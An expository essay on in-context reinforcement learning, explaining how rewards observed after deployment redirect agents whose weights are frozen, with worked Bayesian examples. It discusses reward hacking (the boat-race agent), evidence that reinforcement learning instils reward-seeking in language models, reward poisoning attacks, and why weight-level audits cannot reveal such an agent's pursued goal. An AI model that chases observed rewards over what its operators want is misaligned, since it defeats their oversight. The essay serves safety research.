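# How rewards seen after deployment redirect agents that learn in context

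## Agents that read their own rewards

In in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL), a neural network improves by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. Its input, or *context*, holds a record of its past actions and the rewards that followed them, and its choices change as the record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this behaviour back to work from 2016 on networks with memory. After release, what the agent comes to pursue can depend on rewards that did not exist when it was trained or inspected.

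Reinforcement learning in general is a way of handling a sequence of decisions by trial and error. An *agent* is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number as its *reward*, and passes into a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

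Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return.

A toy world called the Dark Room, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used in their experiments, has all of these parts and very little else. The room is a grid of 9 by 9 cells. At each step the agent receives its own coordinates and no other information about the room, and it can move one cell left, right, up or down, or stay put. An episode lasts 20 steps, after which the agent starts again from the centre. One unmarked cell is the goal. The reward is 1 whenever the agent is on that cell and 0 otherwise. (Strictly, the coordinates are only part of the state, since the position of the goal belongs to it too. The letter s below stands for what the agent observes.)

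If the goal is in column 2, row 8, it is six steps from the centre, so in the best possible episode the agent receives a reward on every step from the sixth to the twentieth, for a return of 15 if γ is 1. But a 20-step route visits at most 21 of the 81 cells, including the centre, so any fixed route misses about three in four possible goals. To do well in an unfamiliar room, the agent has to search for the goal and then remember across episodes where it received the reward.

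### Two frozen agents

Suppose engineers train a network to reach a goal that is always in column 2, row 8 of a grid, and then freeze its weights θ. The network's only input is its position s, so its policy for choosing an action a is π_θ(a | s). If the goal then moves to column 8, row 3, the agent still walks to the old cell and collects nothing, in every episode. The network doesn't receive the reward as input and its weights are fixed, so the new reward cannot change what it does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that once training is over, an agent's actions no longer depend on the criterion that training used to select it.

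Other inputs can still redirect such an agent. If the goal cell lit up, a network with a camera might learn to go to the light. Gato, a DeepMind system that played games and controlled robots, received states and actions as input but no rewards. Laskin and colleagues note that it needed an expert's demonstration in its prompt to take on a new task. Someone could therefore steer Gato by supplying the demonstration, but not by changing only the reward.

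The other agent has the same frozen weights in every episode but a longer input. Its policy is π_θ(a | s, C), where the context C contains its earlier positions, actions and rewards. In the first episodes it wanders. Once it finds a reward of 1 in column 8, row 3, C includes that reward and its location, so the agent can go straight there next time. Laskin and colleagues built such an agent with Algorithm Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning program. Over 1,000 test episodes in the Dark Room, its returns rose to the level of an agent that had trained directly on such tasks for a billion steps. The distilled agent used one set of weights for all goals, instead of the separate set for each goal that the ordinary program needed.

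So there are two places where learning can happen. *In-weights learning* changes the parameters, usually by gradient descent. *In-context learning* changes only the input. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, set the two side by side in a formula that comes to this:

- In weights: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), after which the agent acts by π_θ′(a | s).
- In context: θ stays as it was, and the agent acts by π_θ(a | s, C).

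L is a loss that the program computes from recent experience, and α is the size of the update. A weight update produces new parameters that an engineer can compare with the old ones, but a context update can change behaviour greatly without changing the parameters. One product may use both kinds of update. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two in language-model agents after deployment, and its results suggest that reinforcement learning on the weights can improve how these agents use the experience they retain.

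A network can receive rewards in its input without learning from them. To test whether it does learn, Run and Ding propose holding the observation fixed, swapping the context, and checking whether the policy changes in the direction that the context implies. For example, an agent at the centre of the Dark Room could be given a record in which the reward came in column 2, then one in which it came in column 8. If it learns from reward, it should head left in the first case and right in the second. Run and Ding also require the changed actions to earn more in the task that the context describes. The caution applies to language models, since Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that flipping or deleting the rewards in the context hardly altered how much several models improved.

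What should an ideal agent do with the record? On Run and Ding's reading, successful ICRL has the same effect as Bayesian inference about which task the agent is in. For each possible task ξ,

belief in ξ given C ∝ p(ξ) × (probability of the recorded outcomes if ξ is the task).

In the Dark Room, a task is a goal cell. If all 81 cells are equally likely at the start, each unrewarded visit to a new cell rules one out, so after 20 such visits each of the remaining 61 has probability 1/61. A single reward of 1 then identifies the goal. Training builds the starting probabilities p(ξ), called the *task prior*, into the weights. A network need not calculate any of this explicitly. Under the formula, an ideal reasoner that starts with a task at probability zero will keep it at zero whatever rewards arrive.

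### A reward received and a return requested

A number that looks like a reward can also enter the input before the agent acts. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on sequences of states, actions and *returns-to-go*. A return-to-go is the sum of all rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. At test time, an operator enters the return the agent should achieve. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received and feeds in the remainder. The network produces actions that fit the requested return, and on the tasks that Chen and colleagues tried, the returns it achieved closely tracked the requested ones. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal version of such a model as a family of policies indexed by the requested return.

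Return conditioning differs from ICRL, even though both kinds of agent have frozen weights and reward-like numbers in the input. In the Dark Room, for example, a requested return of 15 is equally compatible with all twelve cells that lie exactly six steps from the centre. The request specifies how well the agent should do but not where it should go. Laskin and colleagues make the same objection, that a target return alone cannot produce the best policy when the agent must explore to find out what the task is. Moeini and colleagues leave the Decision Transformer out of their survey because it does not show the hallmark of ICRL, which is performance that improves as the context fills with relevant experience.

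A return-conditioned agent uses observed rewards only by subtracting them from its target return, so a wrong reward has almost the opposite effect on it as on an ICRL agent. If a faulty sensor reports a reward of 5 in a worthless cell, the ICRL agent treats that reward as evidence about the task and can go back to the cell. The return-conditioned agent uses up its target too early, and with little left to achieve, its later actions should resemble the low-return stretches of its training data.

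### The observed reward and the true reward

In the Dark Room as Laskin and colleagues built it, the reward is correct by definition, because the goal is the cell that gives reward. Outside toy worlds, people want something, and a program, a sensor or a human rater produces a number that is supposed to reflect it. The faulty sensor therefore requires a distinction between the *true reward*, which measures what the designers or operators want, and the *observed reward*, which is the value that appears in the agent's context.

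*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this distinction. In its model, the observed reward in each state is the true reward passed through a distortion, which may vary by state and may leave the reward unchanged. One of its examples is an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. The agent's observed reward was high, but it lost every race, so its true reward, judged by what the designers wanted, was close to zero.

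Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a function of the *observed* history. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a second world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the distortion exactly cancels the change. The two worlds produce identical observed rewards, so every policy behaves identically in both, but the best behaviour in one is the worst in the other. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for that world. Using this pair of worlds, they prove that if every distortion is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

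That theorem assumes total ignorance about the distortion, but a company usually knows something about how its sensors and raters fail. The argument behind the theorem still applies without that assumption. An agent that learns from its context has only the observed reward, its training and its other inputs to work from. If its training and other inputs do not reveal the error, no computation in the forward pass (the single run of the network that turns input into action) will recover the true reward.

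### Three things people mean by "objective"

An agent's "objective" may mean the true reward. In that sense, the objective is a fact about the people who built or run the system, and nothing that happens inside the network changes it.

The word may also refer to the *pursued goal*, the outcome that the agent's behaviour is directed at given its present context. In the Dark Room this is a particular cell. A *redirection* is a change in the pursued goal caused by observed rewards while the weights stay fixed. The pursued goal is similar to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would recover from an agent's behaviour with a perfect method of inference. For an agent that learns in context, the recovered objective depends on when the observer watched. An observer who watched ten episodes with the goal in column 2 might conclude that the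 agent prefers column 2.

A longer study, over many goals, would suggest that an agent has a standing tendency to raise whatever reward it observes. There is now some evidence of this tendency in language models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that preferred one way of writing a Python loop and another authority, such as the developer, that preferred a different way. The other set reversed the preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differed in the grader's favour, the more it depended on what the model believed the grader rewarded. Across checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, this gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The researchers changed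 the beliefs by fine-tuning because models can distrust claims in their context. Their result is therefore evidence of a tendency in the weights, but much weaker evidence that a reward typed into the prompt would redirect the model.

One could object that the tendency is the only real goal here, and that the Dark Room agent always wants reward and learns only where to find it. That seems a fair description of the Dark Room, and no experiment in that room could refute it, because reaching the goal and receiving the reward are the same event. Good performance there therefore doesn't show whether an agent would choose to finish a task without reward or to take a reward without finishing the task. Even if an agent has the tendency, we also need to know the rewards to predict which outcome it will bring about. The prediction is harder still if the rewards stop after deployment. Redwood Research's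 *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AI systems that pursue reward or something close to it, finds it ambiguous what a pure reward-seeker would do when its picture of the situation includes no reward.

The same agent's objective differs depending on which of the three senses is meant, so "objective" on its own is a poor term for any of them. "Pursued goal" is the right term for describing how a few rewards have changed behaviour. "True reward" is the standard for judging whether the result is good, especially when the observed rewards are mistaken or somebody has tampered with them. The standing tendency matters most for a *weight-level audit*, an inspection of the trained network before deployment to establish what goals or dispositions its parameters encode.

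Such an audit of the agent that learns in context would not find column 8, row 3, or any other cell, stored in its weights as the goal. At most, the auditors could find a procedure for turning rewards into destinations and a prior over possible destinations. The agent gets its destination later, from a record in its context that did not yet exist during the audit, so inspecting the weights could not establish which goal it would pursue.

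## How training produces an agent that follows observed rewards

A network can receive rewards as input without learning to use them. If the goal in the Dark Room never moved during training, the network could learn to reach it from the agent's coordinates alone, and gradient descent would do little to make the network respond to rewards. Training methods for ICRL therefore change the task repeatedly without marking the change in the observations. The room looks the same wherever the goal is, so the network must use past rewards to work out where to go.

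The main methods differ in whether they train the network to output the action that earns the most reward, the action a learning algorithm took next, or the action an expert would take.

### Reward as input and as training signal

At about the same time, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) trained recurrent networks by ordinary reinforcement learning. A recurrent network reads one step at a time, and its only memory of earlier steps is its hidden state, a list of numbers it carries from each step to the next. In RL², the input at each step is the environment's new state, the last action, the reward that followed it, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.

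Training runs in *trials*. A program draws a task at random from a family of tasks and lets the network play n episodes of it. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next, and the program clears it before the next task begins. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights θ to increase

J(θ) = average over tasks of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where the sum runs through all n episodes of the trial. If it stopped after one episode, the network would gain nothing by remembering the goal for the next. Because it covers the whole trial, an early discovery pays off repeatedly, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as an implicit need to explore as fast as possible. When Laskin and colleagues trained an RL² agent for comparison in their grid rooms, a trial lasted ten episodes. If such an agent finds a goal six steps from the centre by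 the end of the second episode, it can collect 15 in each of the remaining eight, or 120 in all.

During training, the network receives the reward as an input that can change its next action, and the training algorithm uses the same reward to compute weight updates. Because the two values always matched, the network had no opportunity to learn when to ignore the input. After deployment, the weight updates stop, but the network still receives rewards as input, and they can still change its actions.

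Wang and colleagues tested how much their network relied on the reward input. They used *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, that each give a reward with an unknown probability. They trained the network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 choices each, froze its weights, and ran it on 300 new ones. The frozen network lost less reward to bad choices than two standard bandit algorithms did, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When they removed the reward input and kept the others, the network performed at chance.

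Duan and colleagues found much the same on larger bandits. With ten arms and 100 choices, their network earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for an approximate Gittins method and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 choices, it earned 438.9 against the Gittins method's 463.7. The same network did about as well as the Gittins method when they trained it to imitate that method's choices. This suggests that the gap came from the reinforcement learning that set the weights, not from the network's ability to learn from its input.

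What a network does with a reward also depends on what rewards indicated during training. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network had only five choices among eleven arms. One of the first ten arms, picked at random for each game, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and its reward encoded the position of the good arm, so 0.2 meant arm 2. An agent that ignores the eleventh arm and searches the others can average a total of 11 over the five choices. One that uses its first choice on the eleventh arm averages 20.55, and the trained network did this. After a reward of 0.2, one of the lowest in the game, it went to arm 2 and stayed there. The network raised its total reward without treating each reward as a reason to repeat the action before it.

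### Imitating a program that learns

Algorithm Distillation uses imitation throughout. Laskin and colleagues first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning program from scratch on each of many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first random steps to competent play. For the grid rooms they collected 2,000 of these learning histories. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the part of the history before it. The loss is

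L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾).

Here n is the task number, t is the step number, aₜ is the program's action at step t, oₜ is its observation at that step, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of observations, actions and rewards through step t−1.

The loss falls when the transformer gives a higher probability to the action the source program took, whether or not that action was good. The objective doesn't include reward, and the transformer comes to depend on reward only because the program did. If the program happens to find a goal in column 8, row 3, its weights change and it heads that way more often in later episodes. The transformer has no access to those weights, so to predict the later actions it has to infer from the record what the program learned, and the reward in column 8 is the best clue.

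A network can predict more easily by assuming that the program will keep doing what it has just been doing. A learning program usually changes little within a single episode, so when the context is shorter than an episode, the network can achieve a low loss by copying the nearly fixed policy it sees. A context of several episodes can include a failure, a first success and the change that followed. Laskin and colleagues tested this by training versions with different context lengths. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) began to appear when the context was roughly as long as an episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

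The choice of training data also partly determines how quickly a new reward changes an agent's behaviour. In one test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of 2,000-episode histories, so the program appeared to improve about ten times as fast. The transformer trained on these histories learned much faster in context than the original program had by changing its weights.

The number of different training tasks also matters. In a harder room, Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. Transformers trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not learn in context on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. With few tasks, a network can presumably store the solutions in its weights, so it needs the rewards less.

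Laskin and colleagues' comparison with *expert distillation* shows most clearly that the dependence on reward comes from training on the histories of agents that are still learning. Expert distillation used the same network, long contexts and loss, and its sequences also included rewards. It differed only in using histories from agents that had already finished learning. In most environments the resulting agent did not improve with experience, and in some it got worse.

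An expert goes straight to the goal in every episode, so its history contains no examples of an agent trying the wrong place, receiving nothing and going elsewhere. A network trained on such histories therefore has no exploration to imitate, and the rewards add little to what the expert's moves already show. Laskin and colleagues also filled the contexts of both kinds of agent with records from partly trained programs. The expert-distilled agent improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the policy in its context, while the algorithm-distilled agent kept improving until it was nearly optimal. Expert distillation therefore produced an agent that responds to demonstrations but hardly at all to rewards, although both were in its input throughout training.

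### Predicting the best action

Learning histories are expensive, because each one requires a full run of reinforcement learning. In 2023 Lee, Xie and colleagues, in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that can do without them. To train their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a program repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task from the training family.
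2. Collect a dataset D of interactions with that task, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Random moves will do.
3. Draw a separate query state s and find the best action a* for it in this task.
4. Train the network to predict a* from s and D.

The loss for one example is −Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ), where M_θ is the probability the network gives an action and Dⱼ contains the first j interactions. Summing over j trains the network on short records as well as long ones.

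In the Dark Room, the network can infer which action is best only from the rewards, because the query state, the random moves in D and the cells they lead to contain no information about the goal.

Lee and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that the actions in D may depend on what the agent that collected them had observed so far, but not on any private knowledge of the task. Expert demonstrations violate this condition because an expert's route reveals the goal, and a network can learn to infer it from the expert's actions. Under this condition and some further assumptions, a slightly modified version of the method is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which an agent draws a task from its current beliefs and acts as if that task were the real one.

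At deployment D can start empty. The network then spreads its predictions over many actions, so an agent that samples from them explores without having been trained to. D can also come from another source. Lee and colleagues gave the network records of random play in a 10 by 10 Dark Room, with goals it had not met in training. The average return was 1.1 in those records and 61.5 for the network. If the record contained a step onto the goal, the network went straight there. Algorithm Distillation did less well with random records. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training, which teaches it to infer a better policy than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one.

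The method requires knowing the best action in every training task, but Lee and colleagues found that actions from another trained reinforcement learning agent worked almost as well.

### A learning algorithm or a lookup?

A sceptic could argue that in many of these results the network has only learned to infer which task it faces, or to repeat its best earlier run, rather than learning a general reinforcement learning algorithm. The 81 tasks in the Dark Room, for example, differ only in the position of the goal. An agent could do well there by going to a rewarded cell if the context contains one and wandering otherwise. It would not need to plan, or to work out which of many actions had earned a reward.

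The failure of expert distillation does not refute the sceptic's view, since experts' histories would not have taught the simple rule either. Nor does good performance after a mediocre demonstration, because even a mediocre run may pass through the goal and reveal where it is. An agent that trained on one kind of task and then learned a different kind from rewards alone would be strong evidence against the sceptic.

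Laskin and colleagues' bandit test goes part of the way. It used ten arms and 100 trials. In training, the reward was more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in the evaluation it was more likely to be under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time. The source program was UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", which in a common version picks the arm i with the highest value of

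average reward so far + c√(2 log t / Tᵢ),

where t is the number of choices so far, Tᵢ is how often it has tried that arm, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term favours arms that it has seldom tried. After the reversal, the distilled agent did nearly as well as UCB itself. RL² learned well under the training conditions but generalized less well after the switch, and expert distillation did poorly in both.

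In the kind of bandit task that Duan and colleagues used, and on which Laskin and colleagues modelled theirs, a good arm sometimes gives no reward and a bad arm sometimes gives one. Performance as good as UCB's is therefore hard to explain as a habit of returning to the last rewarded arm, because an agent has to compare arms over many trials to achieve it.

The result is still compatible with task inference. If the 95% means that the best arm was odd in 95% of training tasks, each odd arm starts with a 0.19 probability of being the best and each even arm with 0.01. Suppose, for illustration, that the best arm gives a reward nine times in ten and the others once in ten. Two early rewards from an even arm would then make it more likely to be the best than any untried odd arm. An ideal reasoner with the training prior would therefore adapt too, if it tried the even arms.

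That condition probably explains the difference between the methods. RL² trains a network to maximize reward on the training tasks, where trying even arms is mostly a waste. UCB chooses arms using only pull counts and average rewards, and its formula is the same whichever arms tend to be good, so the switch would not affect a perfect imitation of UCB. Algorithm Distillation seems to have copied a learning algorithm here, though a very simple one that chooses among ten fixed options.

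Other experiments suggest that these networks do more than repeat earlier runs. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, each of two first choices usually led to a different place, but occasionally to the other one, and one place gave rewards much more often. When a reward followed an unusual transition, the trained network tended to switch to the other first choice, which was more likely to lead back to the place where it had been rewarded. An agent that repeats rewarded choices would have made the same first choice again. The transition probabilities never changed, so the weights could store them, and the network only had to infer which place was giving more rewards. Lee and colleagues built a Dark Room with three tasks and trained a network on two of them. They then tested it on the third while giving it demonstrations of the first two, and it combined parts of both routes into a new one.

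Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for the sceptic's view in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*. They added a component to the transformer that finds earlier points in the context where the steps match the most recent ones, and passes on what came next. With this component, the network matched or beat ordinary Algorithm Distillation, and it needed 27 times less data in Dark Key-to-Door. If a built-in lookup saves so much training data, looking things up is probably a large part of what these grid tasks require. This doesn't show that an ordinary transformer solves them the same way, which researchers would have to test by studying its internal circuits.

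The contrast between inferring a task and running a learning algorithm is less sharp than it sounds. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes RL², trained to its optimum, as a free-standing learning algorithm that mimics the Bayes-optimal policy. That policy consists of inferring the task and acting well on the inference. Any good policy for a bandit also has to keep track of past rewards, so successful training will produce a network that does this. That makes the early results less surprising, but no less relevant to redirection, where the important question is how wide a range of tasks the network's procedure covers.

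### Scaling up

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the range of tasks by using Algorithm Distillation to train a 300-million-parameter network on 87 simulated tasks in four domains, including walking robots, robot arms and dexterous hands. On these tasks, the network started with an empty context and improved until it performed nearly as well as the expert programs that had supplied its training data. It also coped with 10% changes in gravity that were not part of its training.

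Vintix did worse on new tasks. It reached 47% of the expert's score at unlocking a door and 31% at pushing a door inwards. It did no better than random actions at picking objects from a bin, and worse than random on a task with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that Vintix cannot yet handle significantly new tasks, which is roughly what the sceptic would predict. However, they also note that experiments in toy worlds had used far more tasks than Vintix's 87.

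The training data for Vintix add a complication. To avoid thousands of reinforcement learning runs, Polubarov and colleagues imitated the look of a learning history by mixing an expert's actions with noise:

action = (1 − ε) × expert's action + ε × random action,

with ε falling from 1 to 0 over the history. Nothing in such a history is learning from reward. The improvement follows the schedule for ε and would happen whatever the rewards were. A network could partly lower its loss by assuming that actions get better as the record grows, or by averaging the noise out of earlier actions. The second shortcut is useless at deployment, when the earlier actions are the network's own, but the first could still help with any task that the network recognizes from the way a simulated body moves. Rising returns are therefore weaker evidence of reward-following in Vintix than in the Dark Room, where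 the observations contain no trace of the goal. Altering the rewards and leaving the rest of the record alone would separate these explanations.

Another objection to ICRL is that an agent can learn only from what its context still holds, and a few episodes may be too little in a large or unpredictable environment. A longer context can hold more episodes, but a transformer's computation grows with the square of the context's length. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) instead used Mamba, a recurrent design whose computation grows in proportion to length. It did better than a transformer of similar size on all four of their simulated robot tasks.

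The effect of longer contexts varied by task. When a running robot had to find an unknown target speed, only the version with a context spanning the entire learning history, thinned to every eighth episode, learned effectively. Versions with shorter contexts stopped improving after their first attempts. When a robot arm had to reach an unknown point, a shorter context worked better. Beaussant and Mounsif's results thus weaken the objection about memory but not the one about narrow tasks, because the tasks within each family again differed only in a target, such as a position, speed or direction.

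In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched from Algorithm Distillation to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and scaled it to 928 million parameters and 209 training tasks in ten domains. They shuffled the interactions in the context and gave the network no information about their order, so it could not learn that later actions tend to be better. They report much better results than before on 46 held-out tasks. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert 100, the network scored 78 to 102 in four domains.

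But those scores come from contexts filled with up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations. Expert moves can reveal the task, as Lee and colleagues' condition implies, so a network might achieve such scores while making little use of the rewards. Runs that start with an empty context are better evidence of whether the agent follows rewards. Polubarov and colleagues report gains over the first Vintix in those runs too, and on the training tasks, most domains show steady improvement from one episode to the next. In four domains, the agent was close to the expert's level from the first episode, so it had little left to learn from later rewards. The larger model is clearly more capable on unfamiliar tasks, but it is harder to tell how much of that comes from following rewards.

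### What it takes to redirect such an agent

If an agent only repeats its best earlier run, observed rewards can redirect it only towards a goal that a run in its context has already reached. The agent must have reached that goal by chance, or somebody must have inserted a record of reaching it. Once that run drops out of the context, the redirection should end, unless the agent has repeated the run in the meantime.

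An agent that infers its task is easier to redirect. One reward may be enough, and the agent can take a route that appears nowhere in the record. But the new goal has to be among the tasks that its training made likely, or at least close to them. If an operator started rewarding a Dark Room agent for walking in circles, the agent would probably take the first reward as evidence that the goal is the cell where it arrived, and go and stand there instead of walking in circles.

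To learn the circling, the agent would need a more general learning procedure that can build new behaviour from many small rewards. It would also need enough exploration to produce some circling in the first place, and a context long enough to hold the results. The first Vintix's failures on new tasks suggest that it had no such procedure, and the results for Vintix II do not yet show whether a larger model has one.

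The training method alone does not guarantee any of these abilities. Zisman and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that in-context learning can emerge during training and then fade as the network comes to rely on solutions stored in its weights. Two checkpoints from the same run could therefore do equally well on the training tasks even if only one responds to a changed reward. Run and Ding's context-swapping test could distinguish them.

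## How a few rewards change the goal, and how far

An agent that responds to rewards may still need many of them before it abandons a familiar goal, and it may never adopt a goal that its training ruled out. The Bayesian account of ICRL provides a way to calculate how many rewards the agent needs and which goals it can't adopt. In this account, observed rewards update the task prior, and the agent acts on the resulting probabilities, called the *posterior*.

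### Two possible goals

Suppose the goal is in one of two places, A or B, and in training it was at A 90% of the time. The rewards are noisy. A visit to the place with the goal pays 1 with probability 0.8, a visit to the other place pays 1 with probability 0.2, and every other visit pays 0. The odds for A start at 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. After each visit, Bayes' rule multiplies them by

(probability of this reward if the goal is at A) / (probability of this reward if the goal is at B).

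A zero at A has probability 0.2 if the goal is there and 0.8 if it is at B, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.25:

| Zeros in a row at A | Odds for A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 88% |

An agent that always picks the place more likely to have the goal leaves A for B after two zeros, although it has never been to B and its weights haven't changed. Of 1,000 such agents, 900 have the goal at A, and about 36 of those get two zeros by bad luck. The other 100 have the goal at B, and 64 of those get two zeros. So of the 100 agents that leave A, 64 go to the right place and 36 are led to the wrong one by rewards that nobody falsified.

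With a stronger prior of 99 to 1, three zeros bring the odds down only to 1.55 to 1, and a fourth makes B the likelier place. In general, B becomes likelier after n zeros if 4ⁿ exceeds the prior odds. The number of zeros needed grows slowly with those odds. Even at a million to one, ten in a row are enough, so making a goal rare in training does not protect well against it. Only a prior probability of exactly zero for B rules it out however many zeros the agent sees.

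The number of rewards needed also depends on how reliable they are. If the goal paid 60% of the time and the other place 40%, each zero would multiply the odds by two thirds, and the agent would need six in a row. In the Dark Room, where the reward is never wrong, one is enough. An agent has to learn this reliability in training, just as it learns the prior. It will apply the same arithmetic to false rewards. This is how Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) attacked agents after training in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*.

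### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is one way to act on a posterior. The agent draws a new task from its current probabilities before each episode and updates those probabilities afterwards.

In the example, an agent of this kind goes to B in 10% of first episodes, in 31% after one reward of zero, and in 64% after two. It therefore shifts to B gradually, and sometimes tries B before the evidence favours it.

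Lee and colleagues proved that their Decision-Pretrained Transformer can behave in exactly this way. Let D be the record, τ the task the agent is actually in, and ξ a sequence of states and actions over an episode. The theorem states that

P(ξ | D, τ) under posterior sampling = P(ξ | D, τ) under the trained network, for every ξ,

where posterior sampling uses the distribution of training tasks as its prior. The proof rests on four assumptions:

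- The network fits its training distribution exactly, so the probability it gives each action equals the true conditional probability in the training data.
- The training data cover enough ground for all of those conditional probabilities to exist.
- The records meet the earlier condition that their actions reflect no private knowledge of the task.
- In tasks with more than one step, the network also receives the states and actions of the current episode so far, and it trained on such sequences with the best action for each state.

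The last assumption, the "slight modification" to the method, is that the network's input includes its earlier moves. This lets it keep heading for the same place. Otherwise it could in effect draw a new task at every step, heading first for column 2 and then for column 8. Lee and colleagues describe the version without this input as a practical approximation. For bandits the two versions are identical.

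Exact fit is the most demanding assumption. Lee and colleagues support it with a standard result that the error shrinks with more training examples, provided the class of networks is not too complex and contains the right answer. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the choice of algorithm used to collect the training records doesn't matter, as long as the records cover the same range of possibilities. The choice of training tasks does matter, because it sets the prior.

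One of their experiments breaks the assumption about private knowledge. They trained a second bandit network on records with extra examples of the best arm, and it learned to behave like an algorithm that subtracts a penalty from the average reward of any arm with few trials. For this network, the number of times an arm appears in the record is evidence about the arm. One could presumably redirect it partly by changing which actions the record contains, without changing the rewards.

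Trained networks show some of the behaviour the theorem predicts. On bandits with five arms, the original network performed as well as Thompson sampling, which is posterior sampling for bandits. Polubarov and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Vintix II by holding an observation fixed, giving the network between 0 and 500 steps of demonstration, and drawing 100 actions each time. The actions varied less as the demonstration got longer. This fits posterior sampling, but it would also fit almost any method that becomes more certain with more data.

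### What the prior rules out

Lee and colleagues derive a guarantee from the theorem that depends on how well training covered the tasks the agent later meets. Let C be at least as large as the ratio of any task's probability at deployment to its probability in training. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the expected regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy) is at most about

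C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The square root means that the average loss per episode shrinks as episodes accumulate.

If the goal at deployment is always B, C is 10 under the prior that gave B a probability of 0.1 and 100 under the one that gave it 0.01. The guarantee becomes ten times weaker, but the agent needs only four zeros instead of two, so the bound greatly overstates how much a rare goal slows this agent down. If training gave B no probability, no finite C exists and the guarantee does not apply.

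An agent can succeed even without a guarantee. Lee and colleagues trained a network on Dark Room goals in 80 of the 100 cells, then tested it on goals in the other cells. Under a prior that contains only the 80 training goals, a reward in any other cell is impossible, so Bayes' rule gives no answer after such a reward. The network still went to the rewarded cell.

A network trained on bandits with bell-curve rewards also did well on bandits whose rewards are only 0 or 1. In another version of the Dark Room, the goal stayed in a corner and the effects of the five actions were scrambled. Given 100 steps of experience, the network found the best policy for all 20 scramblings left out of its training.

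The Bayesian account can still hold if the network's real prior is broader than its list of training tasks, which it probably is. But then we can't use the list alone to work out which goals the agent is unable to adopt. We would also need to know when training produces a broad prior and when it produces a narrow one.

### How many tasks, and how different

The most exact evidence comes from prediction problems without actions or rewards, where researchers can calculate the ideal Bayesian answer and compare it with the network's. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers up to 16 pairs (x, y) and had them predict the next y. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers w, with y = w·x plus noise. They varied how many different lists the training set contained.

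They compared the network with two ideal reasoners. One has a prior containing only the training tasks, and it predicts with a weighted average of them:

weight of training task i ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. However many examples it receives, it can only mix tasks from the training set. The other reasoner has a bell-curve prior over all possible lists, and its predictions are those of ridge regression, a standard method for fitting noisy data.

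With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the reasoner with the narrow prior and did badly on new tasks. With more, it began to beat that reasoner on new tasks. The effect of further training on the same tasks reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). Below that threshold it pulled the network towards the narrow prior, and above it towards ridge regression, even though the narrow prior would have given a lower training loss.

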